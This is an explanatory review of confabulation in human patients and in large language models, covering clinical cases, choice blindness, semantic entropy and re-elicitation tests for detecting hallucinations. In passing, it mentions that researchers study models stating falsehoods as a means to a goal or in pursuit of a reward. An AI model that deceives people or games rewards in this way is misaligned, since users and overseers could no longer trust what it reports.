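# Confabulation in large language models: what it is, how it is measured, and whether it protects what a model already believes

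## Confabulation in people and how the word came to be used of language models

Confabulation is the production of false but plausible content without intent to deceive. Clinicians have described it for more than a century in patients with damaged memories. More recently, people have applied the word to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. The word covers both facts a model invents and reasons it invents for its own answers. Researchers disagree about how to define and measure both kinds, and about whether confabulation ever helps a model keep an answer despite contrary evidence. Both uses of the word come from the study of people, and the experiments on models borrow much of their logic from that work.

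### False memories that fill a gap

The textbook case of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. Patients are alert and keep most of their intelligence, but they can barely form new memories and they lose many years of old ones. Some also tell untrue stories about themselves. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man in a London hospital in the early 2000s. C told the staff that the year was 1976, that he was 42, that Richard Nixon was President and that Margaret Thatcher was Prime Minister (the two were never in office at the same time). He also said that his brother had moved abroad and that the two of them had not met for ages, when in fact the brother was visiting every week. After about ten weeks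 on the ward, he said he had been there for two days. His IQ was 90, against an estimated 101 before the illness, so a general loss of intelligence does not explain much of this. Much of what he said had once been true. For example, he really had been an aircraft technician, but 30 years earlier.

C's mistakes are easy to spot because everyone knows what year it is. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) point out in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that most confabulations are much harder to catch. They quote a 67-year-old patient who, when a doctor asked how her illness began, said that she had had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. A man waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend who was being admitted. There was no friend, but the radiologist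 suspected nothing. In the studies they review, bizarre or fantastic stories accounted for less than 5% of confabulations. Mostly the patients took a habit or an often-repeated event from their own lives and reported it as one particular occasion.

The 1995 book chapter *Confabulation* describes confabulation as "honest lying". The patient typically does not want to deceive anyone and does not know that the story is false.

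Clinicians have long suspected that there is more than one kind of confabulation. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the psychiatrist Bonhoeffer in 1901 separated dreamlike, spontaneous confabulation from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. In 1987 Kopelman revised the terms into the pair that most people now use, *provoked* and *spontaneous*. Provoked confabulations are errors a person makes when a question or a test challenges memory, while spontaneous ones occur without prompting. Healthy people also produce provoked confabulations. An article in Psychiatric Times explains that remembering is always partly reconstruction, which goes wrong when the stored trace is weak, for instance after a long delay.

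Researchers still dispute whether spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders. Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, tested 16 patients with amnesia. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators if they ever acted on a confabulation, and measured provoked confabulation by the number of wrong words patients added when recalling a list. Either could occur without the other, which suggests that they have separate causes and are not two degrees of one illness. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that many real confabulations fit neither category. Part of this disagreement may be about definitions, since acting on a confabulation is different from saying it unprompted. The course of the illness gives the distinction some support. Kopelman reports that spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months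 to three years, while brief errors in reply to questions often remain. Researchers have since measured some features of Kopelman's typology in language models.

### Invented reasons for one's own conduct

A person can also be wrong about why they just did something. Striking examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After the operation, what these patients see on the left goes only to the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot speak. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, describes an experiment he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere then chose a matching picture with the hand it controlled, so the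 left hand picked a shovel for the snow and the right hand picked a chicken. Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked the patient why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, but the patient immediately answered that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called this ability to produce explanations "the interpreter".

In a similar test, the researchers flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere, which could read. He stood, and when they asked him why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, records that investigators at the time thought such answers relieved the discomfort of an action that didn't fit. This was an early version of the theory that confabulation defends what a person already believes. More recent work suggests that the two hemispheres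 are not completely separate. *Visual integration across fixation* cites evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, and report them in words. But a patient could notice that something appeared on the left without knowing that it said "stand up", so the stretching answer still looks like an invention.

People with intact brains do this too. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, which gathered evidence that people often cannot report what caused their judgements and added some small experiments. In the best known, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality, and gave their reasons. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually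 everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs raised the rate of the intended answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide."

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When Maier casually set one cord swinging, people typically saw within 45 seconds that they could make a pendulum. Some had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and every one of these people credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They seem to have picked the explanation that sounded right.

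The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can fairly be expected to reveal only the process. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but the shoppers' explanations still don't account for why they chose the right-hand pair so often.

A more practical weakness of the stocking study is that it shows the explanations were wrong on the whole but not which ones, because any given shopper might have picked the right-most pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got round this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the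 participant the photograph they had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) on the spot, and no more than 26% even counting everything that came out in interviews afterwards. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but using faces that looked less alike made no difference.

Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the reasons for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. Some participants cited a feature that only the face they had not chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others described the face they had originally chosen, saying "because she smiled" of a solemn face, and many gave reasons vague enough to fit either woman. The experiment therefore shows that some participants confabulated, but not that all of them did.

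*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents research on it as the programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article never got. Later experiments found the same effect with sounds, touch, taste and smell. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports pupil and behavioural evidence that people detect swaps covertly, so someone who says nothing about a swap may still have noticed it at some level.

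### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of writing. To answer a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and be helpful, but it still writes one token at a time, and no step in that process checks whether the sentence is true.

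Picking a token usually involves chance, and this is called sampling. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives three possible years for a battle probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% (treating each year as one token). At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Close to zero, the model almost always picks the most probable year, while raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get two different wrong years. Lowering the temperature may make the model give the same wrong year every time, so a repeated answer isn't necessarily correct.

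A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it has stored in its weights. It can also use information in the prompt, such as the question, a pasted document or the conversation so far. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict, for example when the model would name a former prime minister based on its weights but a pasted article names the new one.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so the steps can change the answer and often improve it. But the model may also draw on something that doesn't appear in the steps. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how far it reflects what determined the answer.

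A model can also *abstain*, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, so a model writes it only if training has made it likely enough in that situation. A gap in the model's knowledge doesn't by itself make those words likely.

### The argument over the word

False or unsupported model output is popularly called "hallucination", a looser term that usually includes confabulation as one kind. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation*, draw on psychiatry to argue that "hallucination" is the wrong metaphor. A hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no sensory experiences. Confabulation is a mistaken reconstruction, shaped by existing knowledge, expectations and context, which the speaker does not recognise as mistaken. That is much closer to what a model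 does when it makes something up. They concede that "confabulation" is less widely known and less vivid. They also compare models to a left hemisphere working without its right, with human supervisors supplying what is missing, but their argument doesn't need this second metaphor.

One objection to "confabulation" is that it, too, attributes a mind to the system. Smith and colleagues' short definition is a false memory that is not intended to deceive, and memories and intentions belong to minds. They acknowledge this risk and say they don't mean to imply that the system has a mind.

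Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, offers a better defence of this kind of vocabulary. He applies words like "grounded" to models by a functional test of whether the mechanism a model names matches the measurements. Passing or failing this test implies nothing about inner experience. "Confabulation" can be used in the same way, for content that is false but plausible, when nothing suggests that the system produced it in order to mislead. The last condition matters because researchers also study models that state falsehoods as a means to a goal, and those cases need a different name.

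The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards body, lists confabulation as one of twelve risks in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the general framework it released in January 2023. The profile defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. This definition is wider than most clinical ones and does not mention intent. In a footnote, NIST reports commenters' objection that "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphise the technology. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation".

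NIST also calls confabulation a natural result of how these models work, since the same statistical prediction produces both true and false sentences. The clinical comparison is slightly misleading here, because C confabulated as a result of part of his brain wasting away, whereas a model that invents a reference is working normally. The closer human parallel is probably the provoked error, which healthy people make when pressed to recall something they barely remember.

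NIST also includes "confabulated logic or citations" that purport to justify an answer under confabulation. A made-up citation is an invented fact about the world, which anyone can check by looking for the paper. Made-up logic can instead be an invented account of how the model got to its answer, which can only be checked against whatever really produced the answer. That usually requires an experimenter to control the cause, as Gazzaniga did with his hidden commands and Johansson with his swapped photographs. Either kind of error can occur without the other. C was wrong about where his brother lived, while the man who said he needed to stretch was right that he had stood up and wrong only about why.

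## Confabulation as an arbitrary wrong answer

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at Oxford (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices when it samples tokens. In their example, a model given exactly the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. They propose detecting some invented facts without looking anything up, by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answer changes.

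The definition deliberately excludes cases where a model repeats a common misconception from its training data, states a falsehood in pursuit of a reward, or reasons in a systematically flawed way. Farquhar and colleagues think these errors have different causes and that grouping them all as "hallucination" is unhelpful. Their usage is much narrower than NIST's and nearly the opposite of that in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), where a confabulation is an error that recurs however the question is phrased.

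On the Oxford definition, a single reply is not enough to identify a confabulation, because the test is how much the model's possible answers vary. That variation depends partly on the sampling temperature. Near zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so hardly any of its errors would look arbitrary. The researchers sample at a temperature of 1 and report that the other details of sampling don't matter much.

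### Measuring how much the meaning varies

Counting different answers doesn't work well, because a model can say the same thing in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings with one meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures only the variation in meaning, and computing it takes three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model makes this judgement with the question in view, so "Paris" can count as a full answer. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group.
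3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over them.

If *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the probability of group *i*, then

SE = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ)

In the standard version, *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the total probability the model gave to the sampled answers in group *i*, divided by the total for all the sampled answers. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the researchers first average each answer's log-probability over its tokens, though they admit that this has little theoretical justification. A simpler *discrete* version uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead of the model's probabilities. It performs about as well and works with models that return only text.

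Suppose that ten answers about the year of a battle fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all fall into one group, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all mean different things. Without grouping, the entropy would also be about 2.30 for one correct answer worded ten different ways.

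Whoever applies the method chooses a threshold, and the system can then abstain on questions that score above it or warn the user. Each question gets a single uncertainty score, so if the model gets the year right six times out of ten, the right answers have the same score as the wrong ones.

Longer passages need more work because they make many claims at once. A regenerated sentence of a biography may be about the person's family one time and their profession the next, whether or not the model knows the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a language model to split the passage into separate claims and, for each claim, to write six questions it might answer. The original model answers each question three times. For each question, the researchers compute the entropy over these answers and the original claim, then average the result over the six questions. If more than half of the new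 answers to a question are something like "unknown", they give that question the maximum score. This seems reasonable, since the model made a claim in the passage but declines to answer when asked about it directly. The hardest part is writing the questions, which sometimes miss the point of the claim.

### What the original tests found

The main experiment tested six versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all now several generations old, on five sets of questions, giving 30 combinations. Four sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics, and the fifth came from real Google searches. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because with those passages even these models made too few mistakes to study.

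They report the results as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, so it gave the wrong answer the higher entropy in about four pairs out of five. The share of errors it catches can differ from 79%, because that depends on the threshold and on how many false alarms one will accept.

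The alternatives did clearly worse. Naive entropy, which skips the grouping by meaning, scored 0.691. *P*(True), which shows the model a set of its own answers and uses the probability it assigns to one of them being true, scored 0.698. Embedding regression, a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state, scored 0.687. Semantic entropy also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while *P*(True) seemed to improve as models got larger.

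In a fairly small test on longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people notable enough for a Wikipedia page but not widely covered elsewhere. The researchers judged 45 of the 150 claims in these biographies false. Discrete semantic entropy predicted the false claims better than *P*(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The researchers checked only whether answers were wrong, so none of these figures measures the detection of confabulations specifically. A wrong answer might also be a learned misconception. They argue that their scores are therefore a lower bound for detecting confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a major class of error, because a method aimed only at them beat methods that can in principle find any kind of error. This second inference is plausible but indirect, since embedding regression might have done worse for other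 reasons, such as having only 400 training questions per dataset.

### Errors that never vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had given the correct answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post their research group OATML published to accompany the paper, warns readers not to rely on the method too much for this reason.

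In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Errors that never vary have a semantic entropy of about 0, the lowest possible value, so the best AUROC to expect on them is roughly 0.5.

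In tests of nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy can therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors. Different models also tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Combining a classifier on the original model's internal state with one on a second model's raised AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model may therefore help detect errors that asking the first one again would not reveal.

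A repeated error isn't necessarily a learned misconception, though. A model with no knowledge of a minor battle might still give the same year almost every time because that year appears in many texts about similar battles. The answer would be as baseless as a random one, but semantic entropy would miss it because it measures only how much answers vary, whereas the definition of confabulation depends partly on what causes them.

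### Results with newer models

Later scores are mostly lower. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested semantic entropy on the five original question sets, where it scored between 0.54 and 0.77 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.55 and 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The comparison with 0.790 is rough, because they used a different model to decide which answers were wrong. Their own method, which needs only one answer, measures how spread out the model's probabilities were at each token and combines the average spread with the highest. It scored between 0.64 and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini on the same five sets, but across all 80 combinations of models and tasks they tested, the difference from semantic entropy was not statistically significant.

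Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 on seven tasks, including answering financial questions and reading handwritten cheques. Standard semantic entropy was close to useless, scoring between 0.48 and 0.62, because the sampled answers often all fell into one group. Depending on the task, this happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong.

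Part of the problem with better models lies in how this study grouped their answers. Instead of testing for entailment, Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about, and grouped answers whose embeddings were close. Two answers that differ by one digit in a date can easily end up in the same group. When the researchers used the degree of similarity between answers instead of grouping them, the score for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques. The answers to those tasks did vary, but the grouping had hidden the variation. On a set of finance and law questions, the same change raised the score only from 0.51 to 0.54, so the errors there were probably consistent.

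### When the groups are wrong

Grouping answers by entailment can also separate answers that are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when BSkyB, a British broadcaster, launched its digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. If ten answers split evenly in this way, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, the same as if they had split evenly between two different years.

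For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put the BSkyB answers together, but it can also group incompatible answers, depending on which comes first. If the first answer is "1998", then "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" each match it and may share a group. If one of the full dates comes first, the two dates go into separate groups. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) criticises this kind of dependence on order and proposes letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

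OATML report that their system also made the opposite mistake, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Only "brain" is right, so merging the two hid a real disagreement.

Answers can be correctly grouped by meaning and still vary without any of them being wrong. Pawar and colleagues include a question about how many people sit on a criminal jury, for which the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives each of these in turn has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake. Its answers are not confabulations, because a confabulation must be wrong as well as arbitrary, but semantic entropy measures only whether they are arbitrary.

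### Long answers

Trained detectors now do much better than semantic entropy on answers of several paragraphs, a common use of chatbots. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had Claude search the web to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as real or invented. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations as the model writes. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.87, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90. An adapted form of semantic entropy scored 0.71, though it reached 0.81 on short trivia questions.

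This reverses the 2024 ranking, in which the trained classifier came last. The linear probe still scored 0.87, against 0.60 for semantic entropy, on medical prompts it had not trained on, although the argument against such classifiers was that they break down on unfamiliar kinds of question. The labels are imperfect (a person agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases), but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

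Long answers may be difficult partly because errors lead to more errors. Using four small Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first invented claim in a run with those that came straight after it. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858. This is probably because, once a biography has put someone at the wrong university, the text so far limits what can plausibly come next. The later inventions are arbitrary given the user's question, but much less so given what the model has already written.

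### Cheaper estimates

OATML estimated that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer, and several groups have tried to reduce this. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start from a rough guess about how answers are usually distributed, update it with each sample, and draw more samples for harder questions. Their method matched the AUROC of semantic entropy with 59% as many samples. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal state, even before the model has written anything.

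A simpler measure than semantic entropy may sometimes be enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested two small models, compressed to run on phones and laptops, on trivia questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.69 for one model and 0.89 for the other, while a measure of how many words the answers shared scored 0.84 and 0.87. But the models got only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions right, too few to tell which method is better.

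Ten samples may also be too few for an accurate estimate. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version is too low on average, because the sample can miss answers the model could have given. Ecologists face the same problem when estimating how many species live in a forest from a small sample of animals, and they treat species seen only once as a sign that others remain unseen. In the example above, one of the ten answers had a meaning that no other answer shared. A standard ecological correction, which McCabe and colleagues refine, raises the estimate from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. If all ten answers agree, no meaning appears only once, so the standard correction leaves the entropy at 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

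## Confabulation as an error that survives every rephrasing

Under a newer definition, a wrong answer that never changes can be a clear case of confabulation, even though semantic entropy misses it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Hazel Kim and colleagues call a confident error a confabulation if the model gets the question wrong however they ask it. If some equivalent way of asking gets the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. They class a response such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe 1998" as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination, because it warns the reader that it may be wrong.

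The split is meant to help in choosing a fix. If a model can answer a reworded question correctly, rewording may be enough to fix the error. If it can't, somebody probably has to supply the missing fact or retrain the model. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. In one example, people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

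### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues vary the wording of the question, the instruction that comes with it, and the decoding settings, such as the temperature. None of these variations may add a hint. Each combination is one test condition. Let *c*₀ be the original prompt, *V* the set of other conditions, and *r*(*c*) the model's response under condition *c*. If *r*(*c*₀) is correct, there is no error to label. Otherwise the question gets exactly one label, where *c* can be *c*₀ or anything in *V*, ∃ means "for at least one" and ∀ means "for every":

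- Semantic illusion: ∃*c*, *r*(*c*) is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: ∀*c*, *r*(*c*) is not correct, and ∃*c*, *r*(*c*) expresses uncertainty.
- Confabulation: ∀*c*, *r*(*c*) is neither correct nor an expression of uncertainty.

Adding conditions to *V* can lower the number of confabulations but never raise it. A confabulation has to be a confident error under every condition, so a single correct answer or "I don't know" under an added condition removes the label permanently, even if the model fails under every later one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on how often the model cannot give the right answer.

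Under this rule, though, one lucky guess is enough to keep an error from counting as a confabulation. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and picks at random from 20 plausible answers each time. It has a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 79% chance in 30 tries. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out hints but not luck. In the two models they tested, the median semantic illusion was answered correctly on only 13% and 17% of 30 paraphrases, or about four or five times. Some of these correct answers may well be lucky guesses.

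Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in an earlier study, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked each question six times and credited a model with knowing the answer only if it was right every time. If it was never right, they assumed that it lacked the knowledge, and they excluded questions with mixed results. This makes lucky guesses much less of a problem, but many of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions fall in the excluded range.

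### What hallucination papers have measured

Few researchers had run a test like this before concluding that a model needed outside help. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% used the word for output that departs from a source document, and 4% for output that contradicts itself. By their classification, fixing at least some of the errors in 48 of the papers required new knowledge, and 41 of those papers had not tested whether the errors survived rephrasing. The 41 include papers to which the question didn't apply, so the count somewhat overstates the neglect.

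They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between lacking knowledge and misapplying it. The survey is small, but the respondents answered before seeing the proposed categories, so it is decent evidence that researchers want some distinction of this kind. It doesn't show whether this test draws that distinction correctly.

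### Labels and detectors in practice

The main experiment tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with no documents to consult. Kim and colleagues combined 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions and five decoding settings, giving 450 conditions per question. Labels from only ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though some of that agreement is automatic because the ten come from the same 30. The labels were also fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though its answers matched word for word only 34% of the time.

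All three instructions asked for only the answer. With these instructions, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The researchers then added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4%, expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, and semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

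This large drop is due in large part to the label rule, because a single "I don't know" under any condition stops a question counting as a confabulation. The second scheme only adds conditions to the first, so at least 30 of its 32 points of expressed uncertainty must come from questions that the first scheme counted as confabulations. On those questions, the model answered the original prompt wrongly and with no sign of doubt. A user who asked only once would have seen a confident error, which fits Kim and colleagues' definition of a hallucination, but their rule counts it as expressed uncertainty.

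The share also depends on how readily a model abstains. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that its family of Arabic-centric models usually say so when they can't answer a question from a corrected version of SimpleQA. Most of the open models in its comparison, and two of the three frontier models, almost always guess instead. Two models with the same knowledge gaps could therefore have very different confabulation rates.

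Kim and colleagues used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods saw only the original prompts. Seven of them rely on some estimate of the model's uncertainty, and these gave the following averages:

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
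| Errors missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, "I don't know" allowed | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

Under the answer-only instructions, the detectors found confabulations about as easily as semantic illusions. They missed half of the confabulations only after the label was narrowed to the few errors where the model never expressed doubt, even when allowed to. That figure is also uncertain, since its standard deviation across methods was 33.5 percentage points. The difference in correction rates is much more consistent.

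The researchers don't consider expressed uncertainty to be hallucination, so they regard it as a failure that these detectors gave it their highest scores. This criticism seems mostly wrong when "I don't know" is allowed, because nearly all the errors in that category were confident wrong answers to the prompt the detectors saw, and a user would want them flagged.

Methods that read the model's internal state did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions, while methods that detect doubt in the answer's wording did worst on confabulations. Consistent with this, a classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia errors that never varied, where semantic entropy was close to chance. Correcting confabulations was harder than detecting them. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge had a correction rate well above zero,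 and it was only about 20%.

### Is the result built into the test?

One objection is that these correction rates are circular. If researchers select questions that a model gets wrong under every phrasing, methods that depend on phrasing are bound to fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the extra conditions only to assign labels, and that no method had access to those conditions or the labels. They add that the gap also appears for methods that don't paraphrase, such as those that change how the model decodes its answer.

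This reply shows that no information leaked from the labels to the methods, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A model that has failed a question 450 times out of 450 will probably fail again, whatever method prompts the next try, while a semantic illusion has by definition been answered correctly at least once. Any method that gets the same weights to answer again should therefore do better on semantic illusions. The test conditions also included decoding settings, so methods that alter decoding are less independent of the labels than the reply suggests. Part of the 30% correction rate may come simply from asking again.

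Simhi and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Telling their models to be entirely factual corrected 9% to 51% of errors on questions the models had otherwise always got right, but only about 1% to 3% on questions they had never got right.

The results for outside knowledge are more informative, because the labels don't imply that a confabulation will persist when the model is given a document containing the answer. Methods that use outside knowledge fixed only a fifth of the confabulations they flagged, which suggests that they often failed to supply the right fact, or that the model didn't use it. The labels don't determine the detection results either, since a model can be wrong every time and still show internal signs of the error.

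### Does a persistent error mean a missing fact?

Kim and colleagues say that the knowledge behind a confabulation is probably "absent or inaccessible". Their test can't tell which. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and had a classifier score every candidate from the model's internal state. On 9% of the questions, the right answer scored higher than every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The researchers used only one wording of each question, so rephrasing might have drawn out some of these answers, but even a thousand wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks the fact.

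Reasoning also brings out facts that direct answers don't. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. On the corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once. Even when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated over and over, its accuracy on a single try was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. This filler contains no information about the question, so it should be a legitimate test condition under Kim and colleagues' rule. But Kim and colleagues' instructions all asked for a bare answer, so their 36% probably includes errors that a little reasoning would have turned into semantic illusions.

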